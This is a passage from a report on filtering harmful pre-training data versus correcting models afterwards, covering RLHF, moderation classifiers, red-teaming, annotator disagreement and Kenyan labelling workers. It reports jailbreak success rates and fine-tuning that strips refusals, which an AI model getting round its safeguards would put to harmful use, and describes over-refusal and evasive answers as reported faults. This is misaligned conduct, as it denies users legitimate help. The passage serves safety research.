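Other developers described both methods. In *Gemma* (2024), Google reports using simple rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality text, then training the model with RLHF. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists filters for child sexual abuse material, hate, violence, and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI may have added some of these filters after GPT-4, or it may only have begun to report them then. According to the card, most of the effective testing and safeguards come after pre-training, because filtering alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific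 harms".

In November 2026, Reflection AI described a similar combination for Beam. It filtered the corpus, trained one copy of the pre-trained model for ability and another for safety, and then used both as teachers for the final model.

Among these models, only Llama 2's developer came close to abandoning filters for harm. The developers of the other models from GPT-4 onwards still filtered out some harmful material, most often sexual material, and relied on correcting the model afterwards to deal with the rest.

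### The reasons for correcting later

A model gets most of its abilities from pre-training. OpenAI reports that GPT-4's exam results seem to come mainly from that stage, and that the model did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions before and after RLHF. This gives developers a good reason to want a large and varied corpus, but only a weak reason to keep toxic text. OpenAI had discarded almost 99% of GPT-3's crawl to improve quality. Dropping the 0.2% of documents that Meta's classifier flagged would have barely shrunk its corpus.

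Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a better version of the argument in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They argue that removing toxic text makes the data less diverse and leaves the model with an incomplete picture of the world. This is an interpretation by university researchers. Meta itself made the more modest claim that Llama 2 would be useful for more tasks.

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, gave cost as a reason to correct models after pre-training. Pre-training is expensive, so developers do it rarely, and a mistake in the corpus stays in the model until they train the next one. They can fix a mistake in fine-tuning or monitoring much faster. DeepMind thought this speed would matter when social values changed or researchers learned more about reducing harm.

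Correcting a model afterwards also takes far less data. Meta collected only a few thousand examples of safe answers for Llama 2 before it switched to RLHF, and in one experiment its full set of safety data came to about 100,000 samples. However, DeepMind's comparison covers speed and computing but not the burden on the people who review the outputs.

Developers can also correct a model differently for each product, whereas filtering the training data applies the same decision to every later use. DeepMind gives the example of a chatbot, which should avoid toxic language, and a translation program, which may have to preserve it to be accurate. OpenAI makes the same point about a death threat, which is unacceptable from a chatbot for children but may be fine in a story.

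DeepMind cautioned that whether a particular harm is best handled after pre-training is an empirical question, and that if the later methods fail, the developer is stuck with the problem until the next model. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 look good for ordinary use. The model responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. It also produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5, when given web snippets from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a dataset designed to draw toxic text out of language models. The two models differed in more than their safety training, so some of the improvement may have other causes. OpenAI also acknowledged that the potential to generate harmful content "remain[s] latent" after fine-tuning, and that users could still find ways round the refusals.

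Both DeepMind and Meta mention the risk that filtering erases groups of people. Outside researchers repeated the point, sometimes imprecisely. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites Welbl and colleagues and Xu and colleagues for the finding that removing toxicity from training data marginalises dialects and minority identities. But Xu's results came from detoxifying a model that had already been trained, so they are as much evidence of the risk of careless correction as of the risk of filtering.

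An unfiltered corpus avoids the bias a filter would add, but it keeps the bias of the web. Meta counted pronouns in Llama 2's English training text and found masculine ones in 51% of the documents and feminine ones in 28%.

The last reason is that a model may have to be trained on harmful material to recognise it. DeepMind points out that a developer may use the same model to write answers and to judge them, and that judging them requires familiarity with toxic text. Across the Gopher models, the ability to recognise toxic language rose along with the tendency to produce it. This is only a correlation, but Longpre and colleagues later found by experiment that filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising it.

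That is a good argument about models that work as detectors. It doesn't follow that a chatbot needs toxic text in its corpus to behave well, since a company could train a separate detector on that text. Meta made the bolder claim in the Llama 2 paper that models trained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe, but it gave no figures. Two experiments published in 2025 tested the idea more directly.

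### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li and colleagues started from a theory about how models store concepts. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity can correspond to a direction in the space those numbers describe. Models have more concepts than this space has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for, say, medical vocabulary, suppressing toxicity will also disturb the model's medical writing.

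They call this overlap entanglement. Write the direction of concept *i* as a vector *v*ᵢ of length 1. The entanglement of that concept is its largest overlap with any other:

*E*ᵢ = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

An entanglement of 0 means that a developer can change the concept without affecting the others, and 1 means that the concept shares its direction completely with another. In a toy model with 12 patterns and four dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.43 or more. The researchers made some patterns rare in the training data and found them more entangled than the rest. As they added examples of the rare patterns, the entanglement fell towards the average. By analogy, a model trained on a corpus with almost no toxic text might learn a concept of toxicity that is entangled with other concepts, which would make it hard to suppress without affecting them.

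To test this on language, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. They used C4 as the clean text and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its lack of restraint, as the toxic text. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan posts in steps from 0% to 25% of the corpus, so the total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

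They then tried to make the models less toxic, chiefly by steering. Steering finds the parts of the model whose activity best separates toxic from harmless text, and shifts that activity away from toxicity as the model writes, without changing the weights. The researchers steered 30 of these parts at three strengths. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers and, like RLHF, changes the weights.

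The Perspective API scored the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts from each of two benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column of the table shows loss, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary web text.

| Corpus and treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
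| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% toxic, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Clean, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before treatment but less toxic after it. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. Above that share, toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the steered clean model.

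Comparing the models at equal steering strength slightly favors the toxic corpus, because medium and strong steering did more damage to the model trained on it. Comparing them at similar loss is fairer. The 10% model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering had similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). At those settings, the 10% model did far better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, it did better on both.

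The DPO rows are probably more relevant to developers, since DPO resembles what they do in post-training. With DPO, the toxic corpus helped on both benchmarks at almost no extra loss. It helped much less with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, improving the scores by only about two points.

Li and colleagues also looked for evidence of their proposed explanation inside the language models. They trained simple classifiers to tell toxic from harmless text, each using the activity of only one part of a model. On average, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate for a model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the clean model. The difference is small, but the model trained with 4chan text also had more parts whose classifiers were especially accurate, and steering uses those parts. The findings fit the theory but do not show that lower entanglement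 caused the better results.

The researchers also ran an automated attack with 200 harmful requests, but the results were less conclusive. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 92 requests (46%) for the clean model and 77 (38.5%) for the one trained on 10% toxic text, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The paper's claim to a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic text is too strong for experiments on one small model. Because the researchers added 4chan posts to a fixed amount of C4, the models trained on more toxic text were also trained on more text overall, which may have helped them. In the study by Mendu and colleagues, GPT-4o classified about 4% of raw Common Crawl pages as toxic, and Meta's classifier flagged 0.2% of Llama 2's documents. The closest mixture in this experiment was 5% 4chan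 data. After DPO, the model trained on that mixture scored 19.9 on RealToxicityPrompts, better than the 29.7 for the model trained on the clean corpus, so an ordinary web corpus might bring some benefit. But the study does not support adding 10% 4chan data to a commercial model's training set, and the researchers say that developers would have to find the right share for themselves.

### Removing, rewriting and answering harmful text

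Maini and colleagues asked what developers should replace harmful text with. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on a mixture of educational web pages, code and mathematics. Two classifiers scored each web text from 0 (safe) to 5, and the researchers used the higher score to miss as little harmful text as possible.

One version of the model learned from all the original text, and another only from text that scored 0. For a third, a language model rewrote the text that scored 1 to 3 to keep the facts but explain the risks, sometimes as a lecture or a conversation between parent and child. The worst text, which scored 4 or 5, became conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. The researchers then turned those conversations into articles about the ethics of the behaviour, which they called moral education.

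Every model next went through the same kind of post-training, including examples of refusals. At that point they all looked safe. Even the model trained on the original text complied with only 1.6% of harmful requests. Then the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and tested them again:

| Text used in pre-training | Harmful requests complied with |
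|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education added | 23.0% |
| The same, with tags and tag-guided writing | 8.3% |

The jump from 1.6% to 38.8% is the most worrying result for anyone who relies only on later correction. A customer who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose could unknowingly undo most of the model's safety training. However, the models were small, and a developer can repeat the safety training or filter the fine-tuned model's outputs.

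Deletion alone made matters slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. Another reason may be that their strict filter probably also removed sober discussion of sensitive subjects, from which a model could have learned how to handle them. They also warn that training only on safe text risks a significant loss of factual knowledge, but their results show no sign of it. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was 42.7% with the safe text and 42.8% with all of it.

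Rewriting brought the largest improvement of the data steps, about ten points compared with deletion alone. The paper instead credits moral education with the largest improvement. It reports the resulting figure as 20.0% in the text and 23.0% in the charts, but by either figure moral education improved results less than rewriting did.

These results support Meta's policy less than they might seem to. The improved versions in the middle of the table replaced the harmful web text with explanations of it and demonstrations of how to refuse, which amounts to starting post-training early. Both Li's team and Maini's found deletion alone a poor choice, but Li's found a benefit in raw toxic text and Maini's in treated text, so their results suggest different alternatives to a developer. They are also hard to compare directly, because Li's team measured toxic language and Maini's measured compliance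 with harmful requests.

Timing also seems to matter. In their follow-up study, Sam and colleagues varied when during pre-training they introduced the treated text. Starting in the middle gave the safest results in ordinary use of the model, while starting at the beginning worked best for tag-guided writing.

There is also evidence that filtering need not make a model harder to correct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, reports that the filtered models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* remained "alignable", meaning that researchers could still train them to behave as intended. That study filtered individual tokens to target a particular capability and left the surrounding text in place. The harm from deletion may therefore depend on what a developer deletes and how much other text is deleted with it, which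 is one reason to treat dangerous knowledge separately from bad manners.

### Labelling harmful text instead of deleting it

The tags in the last row of Maini's table are part of conditional training, a middle course that researchers had been trying for some years. The developer labels toxic documents instead of removing them. The model learns to predict text together with its label, so it learns what kind of writing goes with each label. When the model is in use, the developer supplies the label for harmless text, and the model continues with text of that kind.

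In an early use of labels, *RealToxicityPrompts* added a "toxic" or "non-toxic" marker to the start of each document in a sample and trained GPT-2 further on them. In 2023 Korbak and colleagues used labels during pre-training itself, based on scores for how well text matched human preferences. According to Maini and colleagues, this made models of around 100 million weights less toxic than fine-tuning afterwards did. The Llama 2 paper cites Korbak's work among its reasons for not filtering, although Meta does not describe using such labels.

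In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA tested two kinds of label for training documents. One gave the document's toxicity score, and the other stated in a sentence whether the text was toxic. The plain-sentence label worked better, reducing the probability of toxic output by up to 61% without loss of accuracy on five standard tasks.

The method did less well in a comparison by Li's team. On ToxiGen, the two kinds of label reduced the score from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0. On RealToxicityPrompts they hardly helped, with scores of 28.3 and 30.1 against 31.2 for the clean model. So labels may work for some kinds of toxic prompt but not others.

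Maini's tags work differently, because they mark harm inside the text. The researchers inserted a special marker at about 5% of positions, chosen at random, in unsafe passages and never in safe ones, so the model learned to predict the marker wherever the text turned harmful. A program uses what the model learned about harmful text to filter its answers. As the model writes, the program keeps several possible continuations and checks the probability the model gives to the marker coming next in each. It discards the half with the highest probabilities, then chooses among the rest in the usual way.

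With this method, compliance after the mathematics training fell from 23.0% to 8.3%. When Maini and colleagues added the tags only during post-training, the rate was about 30%. The association seems to survive later changes only if the model learns it during pre-training.

The objection to all these methods is that the model still learns the content. A label affects when the model uses what it has learned, and anyone who controls the model can change the label or leave out the program that checks for it. This matters most for open-weight models. Someone who downloads one of Maini's models and runs it normally loses the protection of the tag-guided method. Li's steering is lost in the same way, and an unsteered model trained on 4chan data is more toxic than one trained without it.

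How serious this is depends on the material. A model that has learned some insults adds little to what a malicious person could write unaided, so a developer may reasonably accept this in return for better control. A laboratory method is more serious, because a warning at the top of the page doesn't make the instructions below it less useful. Rewriting has the same weakness if it preserves the facts, as it is meant to. Labelling is not an option for images of child sexual abuse, because the developer would have to keep the images to train on them.

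## How does human review change what a model says?

Human reviewers influence a model indirectly. They record judgments about text, and a developer trains a program on those records. The program may score the model's answers during post-training or filter its outputs. Either way, it has to predict what a reviewer would decide about text that no reviewer has read. Its predictions depend heavily on what the developer asked the reviewers.

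### Ranking answers

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that came out in 2022, is the best-documented early use of RLHF on a general-purpose language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 annotators through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. The annotators first wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Then they ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst, so each ranking gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

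OpenAI used about 33,000 ranked prompts to train a reward model, a language model altered so that it gives each answer a score instead of writing text. For each pair of answers, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here r(preferred) is the reward model's score for the answer that the annotator ranked higher, and r(rejected) is its score for the other one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into the predicted probability that the annotator would choose the preferred answer. The logarithm is natural. The loss is close to 0 when this probability is close to 1, and it grows as the probability falls.

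Suppose a user asks for insults about an ethnic group. The reward model gives 1.2 to a refusal and 0.4 to an abusive answer, and the annotator prefers the refusal. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of that preference is σ(0.8) = 0.69 and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the annotator had preferred the abusive answer, the probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17, and training would have pushed the two scores in the opposite direction, more than twice as hard. Adding 5 to both scores would change nothing, because the probability and the loss depend only on the difference. A score of 1.2 therefore means that an answer is probably better than one that scores 0.4, not that it is safe.

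In the last stage, the reward model replaces the annotators, so nobody has to read the answers. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 further prompts for this.

A reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what the annotators ranked. If the language model strayed far from such text, it could find odd answers that score well and that no person would like. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the score. For a prompt x and an answer y, training tries to increase

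r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this stage, and β sets the size of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points. It has to score well enough to make up for that. OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary pre-training text, because the model had otherwise become worse at standard tests such as reading comprehension and translation.

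The reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-3. Annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt to help it follow instructions. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Annotators who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences.

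The effect on toxicity was much smaller. On prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* with an added instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction it did no better than GPT-3, and when asked for toxic text it was much more toxic than GPT-3.

The model probably produced abuse on request more because of OpenAI's instructions to annotators than because of RLHF itself. During training, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user ahead of harmlessness, so they rewarded the model for doing what people asked, which could include producing abuse. In the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. It left training the model to refuse requests for later work. OpenAI had also tried asking annotators whether an output was "potentially harmful", but stopped because they had to speculate too much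 about how somebody might use it.

### Labelling text for an output filter

To build an output filter, a developer needs annotators to judge individual texts against a set of categories. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the classifier behind its moderation service, which can check both users' requests and models' answers.

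The annotators read text from OpenAI's customers, with personal details masked, as well as public web text. They recorded whether each sample contained sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm or harassment. The first three categories each had a more severe subcategory, which made eight labels for the classifier to predict. The annotators used separate labels for harmless text on the same subjects, such as sex education or a hateful remark quoted for commentary.

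The classifier is a small GPT model that outputs eight scores instead of text. To choose samples for labelling, OpenAI ran the latest version over a large random batch of customers' text and picked three groups. The first was random, so that the training data would still partly resemble ordinary use. The second had high scores and was likely to be harmful. The third had scores near 0.5, where the classifier's predictions were least certain and a label would probably improve it most. Annotators labelled the chosen samples, then OpenAI retrained the classifier and repeated the process. In an experiment, after three rounds, a classifier trained this way had improved more in every category than one trained on random samples.

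Accuracy on a random sample is a poor check of annotators' work, because about 97% of the sample is harmless and an annotator who marked everything harmless would be about 97% accurate. For each category, OpenAI's auditors instead rechecked ten samples that annotators had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier had rated as probably harmful. They also met regularly with annotators to discuss borderline cases and rewrote unclear instructions.

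The classifier still learned some biases. An early version gave the phrase "black women" a high score for hate. It had a similar problem with "all immigrants", probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing that phrase were harmful. OpenAI added 69,000 artificial examples, many of which applied the same insult to a group of people in one sentence and to an object in another. Its score for detecting hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect, but the bias didn't disappear.

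Markov and colleagues also compared their classifier with the Perspective API. Their classifier did better on a test set labelled with OpenAI's categories, while Perspective did better on a set of comments from Jigsaw, its developer. Each classifier was better at applying its makers' definition of harm, so the results don't show which definition is better.

### Red-teaming

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and unusually well-documented project in which 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get Anthropic's models to behave badly.

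At each turn of a conversation, the red-teamer saw two possible answers and chose the more harmful one. At the end, they rated their success from 0 to 4. Anthropic used the choices to train a reward model much as OpenAI had, but counted the less harmful answer as the preferred one. It then used that reward model for RLHF and for a simpler method, in which the language model wrote 16 answers and a program kept the least harmful ones.

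The simpler method made the models hardest to attack, though partly because they tended to evade questions. With RLHF, larger models were harder to attack than smaller ones. Size made no clear difference for models that had no safety training or had only been prompted to behave well. All these models are weak by 2026 standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but evasiveness is a lasting problem. Because a model that refuses everything is harmless but useless, Anthropic collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness and trained its reward models on both.

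Red-teaming also finds only the failures that somebody thinks to look for. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, and some reused a single template, which let them finish more paid tasks. Nobody tried to make the models write harmful code, although the models' training data had included code.

Developers can also have one model write test questions for another. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) reports that model-written questions could be about as difficult and varied as those written by paid red-teamers. But 36% of the human-written questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the model-written ones, which suggests that the two approaches find different failures.

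### Why reviewers see so much harmful material

Harmful text is rare in ordinary use. Only 0.04% of the prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled involved self-harm, so an annotator working through random prompts would read about 2,500 to find one. OpenAI's selection of samples avoided much of that wasted effort, but it also meant that annotators read far more harmful text:

| Share of samples that annotators marked as | Random selection | OpenAI's selection |
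|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Any harmful category | 3.4% | about 40% |

Annotators would find about 70 harmful samples among 2,000 random ones, compared with about 800 among 2,000 selected ones. The additional harmful samples made the labels more useful for training but also made the work more unpleasant, and a developer can't easily avoid this tradeoff. Annotators also have to read severe cases so that a classifier can learn to distinguish them from mild ones.

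Even this selection left some categories short of examples, so OpenAI prompted GPT-3 to write more, and annotators labelled many of the results. Karen Hao, a journalist who interviewed workers in Kenya for her book on OpenAI, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* that they read some of the worst text on the internet, along with text that OpenAI had prompted its own models to write to make the examples more varied. According to TIME, dozens of people at the outsourcing firm Sama spent months reading such text for less than $2 an hour.

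Red-teaming also concentrates harmful material, because a red-teamer succeeds only when the model says something harmful. Ordinary ranking involves much less of it. OpenAI marked about 7% of InstructGPT's ranking prompts as containing sensitive content. Hao says tens of thousands of people do RLHF work, but we can't tell from that figure alone how many of them regularly read disturbing text.

For some annotators, the material is also about people like themselves. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 16 queer participants, most with a technical background in AI, examined several kinds of AI system. The four who discussed annotation worried that queer annotators routinely face concentrated hatred of queer people in their work. The workshop didn't measure how often this happens. The concern still points to a dilemma, because a developer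 who wants to catch abuse that outsiders miss has good reason to have the people it targets review it.

Outsiders can't say how much of this work goes on today, because only developers can report authoritatively on the labour behind data and moderation. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models. In interviews, developers said that disclosing this information was a low priority unless customers or regulators required it.

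### When reviewers disagree

OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers had agreed about as often in an earlier project on summaries, so carelessness was probably not the main reason the annotators disagreed. The reward models correctly predicted annotators' choices about 72% of the time, which may be close to the best they could do with such labels. To save money, OpenAI had only one annotator label most comparisons, so the reward models' training data showed almost none of the disagreement.

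Reviewers can agree less about harm in particular. Anthropic had three more reviewers rate 1,000 of the red-teaming conversations. Agreement among their ratings and the red-teamers' own was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the five-point ratings to yes or no raised this to 0.49, about the same as the agreement on toxicity that Welbl and colleagues found. Judging some conversations also required expert knowledge that the reviewers may not have had. For example, someone who knows no chemistry can't tell whether a confident answer about a dangerous substance is accurate.

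More training for annotators resolves only some of their disagreements. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why annotators disagree. Some misread the task, for instance by judging the user's request instead of the model's answer, which better training can correct. Some rules are vague, such as a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't specify whether a teacher may quote it, but a developer can rewrite them. Other annotators understand the rule but disagree about what is harmful, so any clearer rule has to favour somebody's view. Developers typically settle all these disagreements by majority vote, which can silence the minority that a text is about.

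The people voting often come from a narrow range of places. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) found only eight safety datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and their country of origin or residence. They grouped countries by the values their people express in a long-running international survey. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's cultural group helped to predict their ratings even after the researchers accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

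Culture explained only about 5% of the differences between raters on average, so most disagreement is between individuals. But culture can still matter a lot for particular texts. All five raters from one group with traditional values judged a comment attacking the Catholic Church to be harmful, and none of the eight from a more secular group did.

Saakyan and colleagues estimate that in most of the datasets, roughly 10% of items would probably seem unsafe to only one of four broad cultural groups. If no raters came from that group, those items would be labeled safe. The figure is rough because some groups had as few as three raters for an item, and the researchers counted even mild concern as a judgment of "unsafe". A stricter standard of certainty reduced the share to about 3%.

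Other recent studies also find that labels depend on who supplies them. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that crowdworkers' demographics affected how they labelled harmful posts about US elections, although agreement on satire was low in every group because satire is hard to identify. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, annotators agreed less about models' answers than about users' prompts, partly because of cultural nuance. This is a problem for RLHF, which depends on judgments of answers. It is also a reason to doubt that older training sets work well for other languages and cultures. InstructGPT's data was about 96% English, and only about 5% of the samples for OpenAI's moderation classifier were not in English.

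The same disagreements affect the tests that developers use to decide whether a model is safe. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 academic papers on red-teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the program that judged the outputs.

Wan and colleagues ran eight such programs on the same 1,040 answers from two of Meta's models. The share of attempts counted as successful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the program. One program rated Llama 2 as less safe and another rated Llama 3 as less safe, while a human annotator found almost no difference between the two models.

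OpenAI's moderation service missed 35 of the 48 answers that the annotator considered harmful. Most of those involved misinformation, which isn't among the service's categories. It also flagged 45 answers that the annotator considered harmless, many of them refusals that mentioned weapons. The comparison relies on one annotator, whose judgments other people might dispute, and OpenAI didn't design the service for this purpose. But penalising a model for refusing is an error under any definition of harm.

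### What refusal training leaves in the model

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that refusal training blocks more than 95% of unsafe prompts on some benchmarks. It also reports that, as a side effect, the models begin to refuse harmless requests.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trace some false refusals to the wording of the training examples, which typically contain a stock phrase of refusal followed by a reason. The stock phrases seem to make a model react to superficial cues, so that it may refuse to say where someone can "shoot a good photo". When Kim and Kim trained models on the reasons alone, the models made fewer such mistakes and remained about as safe. Annotators who write or choose refusals can therefore prevent at least some false refusals by giving reasons without the stock phrases.

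More seriously, refusal training hides knowledge without removing it. According to *RefusalGuard* (2026), a small amount of further training on harmful material left one model refusing fewer than 30% of harmful requests. Maini and colleagues had already found that training on school mathematics could weaken refusals too. A little extra training is unlikely to teach a model a whole dangerous subject, so a model that can answer accurately afterwards probably had most of the knowledge already.

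In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the internal activity of three models after similar treatment. The classifiers still scored above 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models still contained the information that a request was harmful, but it no longer reliably led them to refuse.

That finding is about recognizing harmful requests, not about the facts needed to answer them. Many refusal tests have a similar gap. They count any answer that complies as a failure, even if it is wrong, so they can show that a safeguard failed without showing how much the answer would help a malicious user. Developers therefore have to test separately what dual-use information the model can provide once its refusals are removed.

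## What happened to the workers in Nairobi who labelled harmful text for OpenAI?

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending text about sexual abuse, hate and violence to Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco with an office in Nairobi. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation published fourteen months later, described the work. Perrigo used hundreds of pages of the two companies' internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four of the workers, who spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. The documents are strong evidence about money and dates. For daily conditions he relied mostly on the four workers, and Sama disputes much of what they told him.

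OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Sama assigned about three dozen people to the work, in three teams that dealt with sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Most were junior annotators, and more senior "quality analysts" checked their labels. At the contract rate of $12.50 an hour, $200,000 would pay for 16,000 hours, or roughly ten weeks of nine-hour shifts for 36 people. The contracts were due to run for about a year, so OpenAI and Sama probably didn't plan for all the teams to work full-time throughout.

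Richard Mathenge, who led one of the teams, had a degree and several years of experience in customer service. Sama first had him label images for self-driving cars, then moved him to the OpenAI work. In TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, he says that getting any job in Kenya during the pandemic was "a blessing in itself". He and other workers later complained that nobody had prepared them for what they would read. According to Truthout, they said Sama's temporary contracts did not describe the work adequately.

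### What the labels were for

OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that the workers had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it eventually built into ChatGPT. It said their work had also helped remove toxic data from the training sets of tools like ChatGPT. The same labels can serve both purposes because a classifier trained on them can score either a chatbot's answer or a document in a training set.

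The case is therefore relevant to both methods compared in this report. Even if OpenAI had relied entirely on filtering its training data, it would still have wanted labelled examples of the worst material, and somebody would have had to read them. The workers read tens of thousands of passages, a small number compared with a training corpus, but nearly all of them were about abuse or violence.

Much of the text seemed to come from the web. Rowe (2023) reports in the Guardian article *‘It’s destroyed me completely’* that some sample passages looked as if someone had copied them from chat forums. Karen Hao reported that other passages came from OpenAI's own models, so some of the text that disturbed the workers may have existed only because OpenAI needed something to label. Hao told Scientific American that OpenAI wanted the filter because it was preparing to sell its models more widely and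 feared a public-relations crisis if they produced racist abuse.

The workers also couldn't settle some questions about how to label the text. In March 2022, one of them asked OpenAI's researchers whether an explicit story counted as sexual violence, since the character's consent was ambiguous. The document Perrigo saw records no answer.

### What the workers and the companies dispute

Sama and the workers gave Perrigo different accounts of the workload, the pay and the support:

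| | Workers' accounts and TIME's findings | Sama's account |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

A worker with 250 passages to label in a day has about two minutes for each, and one with 70 has nearly eight. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Mophat Okinyi, another former worker, told Rowe that he viewed up to 700 a day, which would leave less than 50 seconds for each. He was a quality analyst, so he may have been counting passages he only had to check. OpenAI said that it set no productivity targets, but Sama paid commission for speed and accuracy, so a worker who read slowly could still lose money.

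Perrigo's and Sama's accounts of pay are closer than they seem. Junior annotators earned a basic $170 a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit, plus any commission. The total of at least $240 falls within the range of $210 to $323 that Sama gave in a statement quoted by Condia. The lowest hourly figures differ by only 14 cents. The two sides disagree mainly about the top of the range, and Sama declined to say which jobs paid anything near $3.74 an hour. Mathenge recalled that he and his colleagues earned about $1 an hour and sometimes less, which is lower than either side's figures. Perrigo had payslips, so his range is probably more reliable than Sama's.

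Whether this was good pay for Nairobi depends on which minimum wage it is compared with, because Kenya has several. Perrigo chose the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, $1.52 an hour, which was more than most of the annotators took home. Sama said that it paid more than double the Kenyan minimum. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, cites some independent support for Sama's claim, a study by two economists that put pay at its delivery centre at about $301 a month with benefits, roughly 2.5 times the formal minimum.

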